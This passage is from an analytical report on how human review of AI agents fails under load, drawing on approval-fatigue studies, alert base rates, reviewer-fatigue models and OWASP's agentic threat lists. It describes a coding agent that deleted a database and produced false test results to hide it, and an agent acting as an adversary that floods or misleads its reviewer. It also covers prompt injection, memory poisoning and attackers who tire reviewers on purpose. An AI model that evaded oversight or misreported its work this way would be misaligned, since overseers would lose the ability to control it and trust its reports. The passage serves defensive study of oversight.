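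Rarity probably explains some of the difference. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed far more cancers when cancers were rare, while the volunteers here saw an unsafe or unrequested action every two or three prompts. The volunteers also had nothing else to do, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and the prompts interrupted them. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. For everyday use of a coding agent, where danger is rare and the user is busy, the low figure seems the better estimate. The higher figures are closer to what people can do when reviewing is their whole job, and even then people shown a conventional prompt missed more than half of the unsafe requests.

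The actions also differed in kind. Many of Yan's unrequested actions were mild, and approving one wasn't always a mistake. Among people who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Someone may be happy for the agent to make a phone call they forgot to ask for, but whether to approve a shell command that wipes a database depends less on personal preference.

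Yan also tested whether people review better when they have fewer actions to review. For 44 participants, an AI model approved eight of the required actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for the participants to judge. They blocked about 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who judged all 18. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to build up, and fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

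A third group, of 35 people, set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and overall they blocked only about 40%. Yan estimates that they did 20 percentage points worse, plus or minus 12, than the people who approved everything individually. Late in recruitment Yan assigned new participants only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the result suggests that people who ask to be consulted may not look closely when they are.

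### Plans, live watching and later review

If experienced users have moved to other methods of oversight, what matters is how well those methods work. Plans look promising at first. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts to them, Anthropic reports. (In March the company put the approval rate for single actions at 93%.)

Neither number measures how often people catch dangerous actions. Most single actions are safe, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. People also reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. The programmer at the shop might send one back because it puts the tax code in the wrong file. The 39% does suggest that people read plans and form opinions about them, which we can't say with confidence about single prompts.

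Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, which compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people supervised it through plans, but these people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it had appeared on the screen. Agreeing a plan seems to work mainly by preventing problematic actions, so a programmer who has approved a good plan still needs other protection in case the agent departs from it.

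*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides the most favourable evidence for watching agents live. It studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example by hiding terms or preselecting an expensive option. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They avoided it by being cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is sensible when little is lost by stopping. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page, and eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

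People did far worse when the agent itself was misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Three-quarters of the participants felt confident they could spot risks from AI, but only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were more easily deceived in some scenarios. The researchers didn't tell participants to look for attacks, which makes the study closer to Anthropic's experiment than to those in which people knew their job was to judge requests.

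People have more time when they review an agent's work afterwards, but they still miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web agent that displayed its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was there to correct mistakes.

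Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a better display, which showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a clearer log may not solve the problem.

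*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how later review fails. In the study, 36 people did short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks per person, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at four or five out of five.

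In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so laziness doesn't explain the missed defects. But they often did the wrong kind of checking. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

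Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This weakens the hopeful reading of Anthropic's usage figures, because experienced users may have changed their method without getting better at finding mistakes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

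These were ordinary bugs, not dangerous actions. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the 39% depends heavily on which bugs Dissanayake and colleagues chose. Participants improved with practice, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. But by then they had seen their first-round results, which at least one said had made them suspect a trap. Programmers rarely get such prompt feedback on the mistakes they let through.

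Some tasks also contained an obvious defect that made the tests fail. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could be badly off. If the effect is real, though, a single success was enough to make people less careful, and a good coding agent succeeds many times in a row.

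## When does asking for more human review make an agent less safe?

An agent that asks for too much review can end up less safe than one that asks for less, because review takes time and attention. Suppose the online shop now runs 20 coding agents, each proposing 60 actions an hour. One programmer reviews them and spends 15 seconds on each action, about as long as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent on a conventional prompt. Reviewing an hour's 1,200 actions would take five hours, so the programmer can check only a fifth of them. The volunteers needed 33 seconds when the prompt spelled out the consequences. At that rate, reviewing an hour of the agents' work would take 11 hours.

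If every action needs approval, the agents have to wait. The programmer clears 240 requests an hour, so the 20 agents do the work of four. To keep them all busy, the programmer would have to answer a request every three seconds, which leaves too little time to read most of the requests.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, treats requests for human review as a queue. If λ requests arrive per hour and each of c reviewers can handle μ per hour, the reviewers are busy for a fraction ρ = λ/(cμ) of the time. The expected wait grows without limit once ρ reaches 1, but it is already long when ρ is close to 1. For a single reviewer who handles an average of 240 requests an hour, the standard formula for the average wait, ρ/(μ − λ), gives one minute at 80% of capacity, almost five minutes at 95% and about 25 minutes at 99%.

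A wait for human review matters most when the agent has already acted and somebody has to undo the damage in time. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the period in which an action can still be reversed. If no reviewer can get to a request within that period, the system refuses the action automatically. This is safe, but the agent fails at some legitimate work because nobody was free to approve it.

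The shop could instead review only some of the actions. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that check AI-generated work, finds that when reviewers' attention is scarce, the best rule is to check fewer outputs. Reviewers let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less effort on the riskier work they do check. That seems reasonable for drafts of customer-support replies, but for agents that can delete order records, it is reasonable only if something can reliably pick out the dangerous actions.

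### Why most alerts are false

A larger company's agents might perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 1% of the safe ones, it raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At two minutes each, the alerts take about 34 hours to check, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day.

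The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of safe actions that it flags, then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When danger is rare, there are so many safe actions that even a small f produces far more false alerts than real ones. Catching all 10 dangerous actions instead of nine would add only one real alert. Cutting the false alarm rate changes the reviewers' workload much more, as the table shows for a monitor that catches nine of the 10.

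| Safe actions wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours to check at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% | 3.6 |
| 0.01% | 19 | 47% | 0.6 |

In practice, a monitor with a stricter alert threshold usually also catches fewer dangerous actions, so the lower rows are hard to achieve.

Expecting most alerts from an accurate monitor to be real is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. In 2000, Axelsson applied the idea to software that detects network intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it.

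Some detectors built for AI agents have a much higher false alarm rate than 1%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that examines an agent's run and judges whether an attacker has taken control of the agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a random hijacked run above a random clean one about 88% of the time. But when set to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs were hijacked. If one run in a thousand were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

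The result also depends on which harmless runs the researchers include. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those chosen to be hard to classify, so a test full of easy cases would make it look much better than it is. More than half of the alerts from one simple detector based on word frequencies were real at a 2% attack rate, but that rate is still far higher than in a typical coding agent's work.

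A second automated check can shorten the queue. In OpenAI's illustrative figures for Codex, three actions in every 10,000 reach the user. At that rate, reviewers at the company with 100,000 actions a day would see 30, which would take an hour at two minutes each. But a lenient check would also shorten the queue, by approving actions that people should have reviewed.

### How security teams cope

Security teams have for decades had more alerts than they could review. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person team that protects the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, analysing 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. After the centre began blocking some attacks automatically in 2020, software dealt with 45% of the alerts, but about 13,764 a day remained. At two minutes each, reviewing those would take 459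 hours a day, or 51 hours per team member.

In that later period, only 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts (0.01%) came from attacks that succeeded. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which probably make up nearly all of the 1,114. At 3:42 in the morning, the intruder got in through a database account with no password. The first alert followed two minutes later, but no analyst recognised the attack until 7:11. The team discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning. Agents that run overnight would have the same problem if their reviewers work during the day.

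The network alerts still could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records. The centre's alert volumes may not be typical, because its network is unusually open so that outside researchers can use it.

Surveys suggest that other teams also leave many alerts uninvestigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37%. That is about 229 investigated alerts per person, or roughly two minutes for each in an eight-hour day. SANS, which trains security staff, reports that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated, based on its own 2025 survey.

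Two minutes may be far too little. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. At 45 minutes each, the hypothetical company's 1,009 daily alerts would take about 757 hours to investigate. But the median organisation in that survey received about 100 alerts a day, so the two surveys probably cover different kinds of company or count alerts differently. Both Prophet and Crogl, the company that commissioned the Ponemon survey, sell AI tools for investigating alerts, so they gain if the problem looks severe. The measurements at the supercomputing centre are better evidence.

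Better detectors would remove only some of the false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed security staff for *99% False Positives* and found that most of what people called false positives were "benign triggers", events that the software detects correctly but that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. Yang and colleagues traced 49% of the later alerts to benign triggers. In the shop, a monitor might correctly report that an agent has deleted a table when the programmer had asked it to. To avoid that alert, the monitor would need to know what the programmer had authorised as well as what the agent did.

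False alarms may also make people worse at reviewing, besides taking up their time. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that more than 95% of an intrusion detector's alarms are often false, and cites research in which people performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms common. If so, reviewers will check the thousandth alert less well than the first, and an estimate of the hours they need will understate the problem.

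### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens to an agent's safety when its reviewer gets tired. An automated check gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a chosen threshold and escalates the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold means more escalation. The reviewer's reliability, which is the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

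r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, slope is the reliability lost with each further request, and r_min is the lowest reliability can fall. If C is 25, slope is 0.02 and r_min is 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 requests. At request 45, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. It reaches 0.2 at request 65 and stays there.

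A dangerous action can get through if the automated check allows it without human review, or if the check escalates it to a reviewer who is too tired to stop it. Escalating more actions reduces misses by the automated check but increases misses by the reviewer. Turan ran the model with different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through in total.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
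|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan used 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. So when the reviewer had a capacity of 25, about 35 dangerous actions got through at the best rate, and about 47 got through when the reviewer had to judge every action.

The formula also shows when one more request does harm. Suppose the reviewer will handle more than 65 requests today, and the agent adds one near the start, while the reviewer is fresh. The extra action gets a careful review, but every later request moves back one place. The 40 requests on the sloping part of the curve each lose 0.02 of reliability, a total loss of 0.8. The extra request makes the agent safer only if its action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the later actions.

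At the company with 100,000 actions a day, about one in 112 flagged actions is dangerous, compared with one in 99,000 unflagged actions. If the reviewers already have more alerts than they can judge carefully, adding randomly chosen unflagged actions would therefore make the company less safe. But a reviewer with the same capacity who gets only ten requests a day could review another ten just as carefully, and the extra review could only help. Whether more review is dangerous thus depends on how much spare capacity the reviewer has and how well the automated check chooses what to escalate.

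### What the model assumes

The fatigue curve is an assumption. Turan took the general idea from evidence that people get tired, but didn't fit the curve to anyone's behaviour, and describes the result as modelling, not a finding about real people. If reviewers never tired, it would be safest to have them judge everything. The result that more review can make an agent less safe therefore follows from the assumption, and the simulation mainly shows how large the effect could be.

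In the model, a fresh reviewer also makes no mistakes. This is far too generous, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and 5% later on. Turan accepts that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the model's figures for the share of dangerous actions that get through are probably too low.

The 125 actions are real test cases, but Turan chose many to be difficult. Some, such as installing a software package, could be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. Others hid a destructive command in encoded text. Turan alone labeled the actions, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. That makes two-thirds of the actions dangerous, whereas most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. In everyday use, the test's best escalation rate of 64% would send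 a reviewer a huge number of safe actions, so the right rate there is probably far lower.

The penalty for escalating everything also seems to depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones had been spread evenly through the queue, the formula would give a miss rate of about 51% under full escalation with a capacity of 25, instead of 57%. This suggests that more of them came late in Turan's list, when the simulated reviewer was tired.

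Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree about which actions were risky, but used an AI model to play three reviewers instead of asking people. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

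Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone gave 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the reviewers agreed about 71% of the time. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real programmers may well disagree as much, but three sets of instructions to a language model can't establish that. The personas' majority view matched Turan's labels for 74% of the actions, so different labels would give somewhat different results.

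Without fatigue, Turan's own scoring would favour escalating almost everything. It counts allowing an action that should have been blocked as 50 times worse than bothering the reviewer with a safe one. On these difficult cases, the automated check could avoid every miss only by escalating nearly all the safe actions too. A company that set its threshold this way, without considering the reviewer's attention, would choose exactly the policy that the fatigue model warns against. (Turan also simulates an attacker who deliberately tires the reviewer out.)

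### Earlier work on sharing decisions with people

As Turan acknowledges, the idea of a tiring reviewer comes from learning to defer, a field that trains software to decide whether an AI system or a person should handle each case. Most of this work treats the person's accuracy as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that tracks how many cases the person has already judged. Its simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then become less accurate. FALCON learns to save their attention for the cases where it will help most, within a set limit on how many it can send them.

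Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, including slides of colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over the full range from all-human to all-AI decisions, was about one to three percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. Splitting the work between the simulated experts and the AI was more accurate than using either alone when the experts tired, but had no clear advantage when they stayed accurate throughout.

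Zhang and colleagues simulated their experts, but they also tried a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose success at spotting abnormal mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. This decline is much gentler than Turan's. The calculation for one extra request works with any such curve. To justify the request, the extra action must be at least 1 − (tired catch rate ÷ fresh catch rate) times as likely to be dangerous as the later ones. This threshold is about 15% for the radiologists and 80% for Turan's reviewer. It would be about 71% for Anthropic's testers, if fatigue caused the whole decline in their figures. So the argument for holding back requests is strong if people review agents as those testers did, and much weaker if they tire like the radiologists.

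*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes another system, DeCCaF, which deals with limited time instead of declining attention. It distributes possible fraud cases among several experts, each of whom can take only a certain number. It considers the whole batch together, because a case that deserves review on its own may not deserve one of an expert's few remaining places. Each expert's error rate stays the same however many cases they have judged, and the experts' answers are again synthetic.

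*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 agent-monitoring experiment in which sending people selected cases, instead of all of them, raised the share of bad behaviour caught by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. This is some evidence for selective review, and better evidence than a simulation, though it doesn't show that fatigue was the reason.

### Agents that know when to ask

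How much review an agent needs also depends on whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

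R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the accuracy of the reviewed ones. Nobody actually reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%.

Each system's threshold was chosen on half the questions and tested on the other half. A system passed if its reliability was at least 76%, with 95% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But people needed to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so clinicians would spend less time confirming correct answers.

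The size of the gap depends on the target and on how finely each system reports its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so the only workable option was to review everything. In some other pairs, the system with the better confidence signal needed more review at this target because its nearest available threshold was stricter than necessary.

The assumption that reviewer accuracy stays at 90% matters more. Under it, no system could exceed 90% reliability, however many cases people reviewed, and every system had to send them more than 90% of its cases to reach a target of 85%. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to meet the 76% target, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore needs its reviewers to be more accurate while also giving them more cases, which is likely to tire them more.

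In this kind of work, review can also do direct harm, because a tired clinician can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. By contrast, a tired person who approves a dangerous command leaves the shop no worse off than if nobody had looked at it. If clinicians are right less often than the agent on the cases they receive, sending them those cases makes the results worse, even without counting the effect on later reviews.

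### Oversight saturation

All these problems grow when agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than the people overseeing them can follow. Each added agent increases the activity to oversee. This leads to automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill. They warn that saturation can set in long before anything fails without anyone noticing, because a person still approves every request.

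Each review also takes longer when several agents work together. The reasoning behind an action may be spread across several agents' logs, so a reviewer who reads only the final request can miss where the problem began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, and the gap between the mistake and its visible result was typically two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. An AI model did the analysis, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A reviewer looking for that evidence may have to read most of the log, which takes far longer than 15 seconds.

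At the companies that build the most advanced models, people already review very little of what agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors do most of the checking of agents used in AI research and development, and less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. One of its estimates is 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review 0.00005% to 0.0001%, or about 50 transcripts.

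Such a low rate may be reasonable. Reviewers could read fifty well-chosen transcripts much more closely than fifty thousand, and a sudden surge of flags could overwhelm reviewers who now have time to read carefully. But this reasoning holds only if the monitors choose well and the reviewers recognise problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of these human reviewers comparable to the tests of the AI monitors. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload, which would also show how many requests they can handle before they start missing errors.

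## How could an adversary exploit an overloaded reviewer?

Ordinary work can overload a reviewer, and an adversary could do so deliberately. Attackers have already done this to people who approve logins on their phones, and security specialists expect them to try it on people who approve agents' actions.

### Repeated login requests

Many companies protect their accounts by requiring employees to approve logins in a phone app after the password is entered. Someone who has stolen the password can't get in unless the employee presses "approve", but every attempt sends another request to the employee's phone.

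In September 2022 an attacker got into the ride-hailing company Uber this way. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, which blocked access until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider access to internal tools, including the company's messaging service. Uber said the attacker appeared to have downloaded some internal messages, and had accessed or downloaded information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber was still investigating, but had seen no sign that the attacker had reached customers' card numbers, their trip histories or the systems behind its apps.

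An adversary can exploit repetition even if the reviewer never tires. A person who rejects 99% of false requests, each independently of the last, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of accepting at least one of 100. Fatigue raises that chance. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists several reasons people accept repeated login requests, such as pressing the button by accident, wanting the notifications to stop, or assuming that one of the requests must be genuine. Uber didn't say which of these applied to its contractor.

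MITRE, a US non-profit, catalogues techniques that attackers have used. It added an entry for this one, *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* (2022), five months before the Uber breach. The groups listed there include Lapsus$, which Uber believed was behind the breach. CISA calls the technique "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing" (MFA, or multi-factor authentication, is a login that needs more than a password). Both organisations recommend training users, but they also treat the one-button request as a weak design that companies should replace.

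CISA recommended number matching as an interim fix. The login screen shows a number, and the employee has to type it into the phone app instead of approving the login with one click. An employee who isn't logging in doesn't see the number, so they can't approve the request by accident or just to stop the notifications. Each request also has its own number, so an attacker gains nothing by sending more.

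Number matching still leaves people open to phishing, in which an attacker lures them to a fake login page. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) ranks number matching below methods such as physical security keys. Push bombing doesn't apply to keys because there is no stream of requests for a tired person to approve.

An agent's approval prompts would be harder to fix this way. An employee knows whether they are logging in, so they can answer correctly in a second. A programmer who sees a command from an agent usually did start that agent, and has to work out what the command will do. Making the programmer type a code would prove that they were at the keyboard, but not that they understood the command. Asking for the name of the database that the agent is about to change would be closer to number matching, as long as the programmer had to look up the name rather than copy it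 from the prompt.

CISA also tells companies to investigate refused login requests, because a refusal may mean that somebody else has the password. This advice is easier to apply to agents. A programmer who refuses a strange command should find out why the agent proposed it, because refusing the command doesn't remove whatever misled the agent, and the agent may try something else a minute later.

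### Outsiders, insiders and the agent itself

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, describes 17 threats to AI agents in *Agentic AI* (2025). The threats come from outsiders, people with legitimate access and the agents themselves. Each kind of adversary exploits different limits in the reviewer.

An outsider with no access to a company's systems can still influence what its agent reads. Agents don't reliably separate information from instructions, so an agent may follow instructions hidden in an email or a web page as if its user had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It mainly exploits the reviewer's trust, because the request comes from their own agent in its usual style. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker causes an office assistant to give the wrong bank details for a supplier, and an employee sends the money. This can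 happen even if the employee isn't busy or tired, because to catch the error they would have to check the details somewhere else, which is the work they were using the assistant to avoid.

Malicious users and insiders already have permission to give agents work. OWASP describes them slipping in deceptive tasks, changing priorities and giving agents too much to do. If people review the results, the added volume leaves them less time for each check, and the extra requests look legitimate because they come from a real colleague. An insider can also benefit when a request passes through several agents, because the last agent and the reviewer may both assume that somebody has already validated it.

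A simpler problem with coding agents is that the user usually answers the approval prompts, which protect nobody if the user is the adversary. The online shop would need a second person to approve deployments, and the adversary could then exploit that person's attention.

The agent itself could be the adversary if its aims conflicted with its overseer's. OWASP lists this threat and notes that it can arise without malicious input. Such an agent would be well placed to exploit complexity and trust, because it decides how to divide the work and often writes the explanation the reviewer reads. It could also generate many requests. The only way to check its account of a long task may be to read the whole log, whereas an employee can check a supplier's bank details against an old invoice. One of OWASP's remedies is to have a person confirm high-risk actions, which puts the burden back on the same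 reviewer.

### Overload and misplaced trust

OWASP calls attacks on the reviewer's capacity "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" (T10 in its list) and describes three forms. An attacker might swamp reviewers with tasks, false deadlines and complicated decisions until they rush their approvals. An attacker who controls the review screen might hide the information that matters. Or an attacker might introduce inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know what to believe, which makes their oversight less effective.

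To counter T10, OWASP recommends scoring requests by risk, so that people see the riskiest first and software approves the low-risk ones. It also suggests limiting how many notifications and requests agents can send, sharing the work among reviewers, and giving them short AI-assisted explanations.

Most of this fits the evidence on alert overload, but an adversary can adapt. If software approves low-risk actions, the attacker will try to make a dangerous one look low-risk, as with the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If requests are limited and the agent acts without approval above the limit, the attacker can use up the allowance and then get a dangerous action through unreviewed. If the system refuses requests above the limit, the attacker can use up the allowance to halt legitimate work. For deletions and payments, a halt is usually better than acting without approval.

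In December 2025, OWASP published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. One entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09), is about people approving things because they trust the agent too much, though no entry is specifically about overload. In an example from Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, an assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. But an attacker has corrupted the assistant's stored memory, which influenced the check, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. A single convincing request is enough here, so giving the employee fewer payments to review wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

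Velida, in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, quotes OWASP's nine recommendations for ASI09 and tries them out on an agent that answers questions about his health data. Several are meant to make people more sceptical, including labels such as "low certainty" or "unverified source", red borders around high-risk recommendations, and a button for reporting suspicious behaviour, which can trigger a review or temporarily restrict the agent. Others give investigators and monitors tamper-proof logs, checks for exposed data and risky actions, and alerts when an agent departs from its approved workflow.

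Two of the nine measures would stop some actions regardless of how alert the reviewer is. One attaches a verifiable record of the source to every recommendation and has software block any action without that record. The other separates previewing an action from carrying it out, so the agent can't change anything while the user is still looking at its plan. The source record seems more useful against the false supplier details, since it doesn't rely on the employee doubting a fluent message. It would fail if the attacker had corrupted the trusted source.

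The remaining recommendation is to require several approvals, or a person's approval, before risky actions. This may be right for a large payment, but requiring it widely would add to the overload that T10 describes. Red borders would also lose their effect if overused, because reviewers would get used to them.

OWASP's advice on the two threats also conflicts. For T10 it recommends AI-assisted explanations so that reviewers can decide faster, but for ASI09 it recommends plain-language risk summaries that are "not model-generated rationales". Both recommendations are reasonable, because a busy reviewer needs a summary but a hijacked agent would write a reassuring one. The best compromise is probably to build the summary from facts that the agent can't alter, such as where a payment is going or how many records a command would delete.

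### Tiring the reviewer on purpose

Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, using the same assumed fatigue curve as the model of escalation rates. One policy sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, and a more selective policy sent 26%. If the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, the first policy uses up that capacity after about 28 routine actions and the second after about 96. The selective policy protected the reviewer for longer, but an attacker who kept going wore the reviewer out under either policy.

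The comparison makes the selective policy look better than it is in one way, because the simulated malicious action always reaches the reviewer. In practice, a policy that escalates fewer actions may let some malicious ones through without review. But the simulation also overstates the attacker's chances, because its reviewer never gets suspicious. A programmer who received dozens of pointless requests might stop the agent and look at what it had been reading.

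A flood would also probably matter less in practice than in the simulation, because Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and an attacker would gain only about 12 percentage points by exhausting reviewers like them first. A company that defended only against floods would still be exposed to those early misses, which are the bigger weakness.

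### Evidence of real attacks

There is much less evidence of attackers deliberately overloading the reviewers of AI agents than of attackers doing the same with login approvals. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, insist that the ten risks are not theoretical. They write that polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions, but they don't name a case, as they do for six of the other nine risks. Sotiropoulos's story of the fraudulent payment doesn't identify a company, and neither do the three T10 scenarios. More than 100 researchers, companies and others contributed to the Top 10, according to OWASP (2025), so it is a good guide to what specialists worry about, but it can't show how often these attacks happen.

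In one of the named examples, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a real database and, according to OWASP, produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between test and live systems, among other causes, and doesn't suggest that the agent overloaded anybody first. The incident is better evidence that an agent can misreport its work than that agents exploit tired reviewers.

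Experiments offer some support for the concern about trust. Few participants in Li and colleagues' study noticed anything wrong with their compromised agents. The flooding result, however, comes from a simulation, and Turan leaves a study with real reviewers to future work.

The lack of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring. Companies have used agents widely for only about two years, and a successful attack would leave a log entry that looks like any other approval, so an investigator could easily blame user error. OWASP advises companies to flag high-risk actions that a reviewer first refused and later approved under suspicious conditions. The requests sent to Uber's contractor would have shown a similar pattern, with several unapproved logins before one approval.

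## What can be done with limited human attention?

A company that can't hire enough reviewers can make better use of the ones it has in four ways. It can limit what its agents are able to do, which takes people time before the work starts but little afterwards. It can let software make the routine decisions, so that people step in only for cases the software can't handle. It can help reviewers judge better, which usually means spending longer on each decision. Or it can make it quicker to stop an agent, which helps only if a person or a program is monitoring it.

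### Giving people less to review

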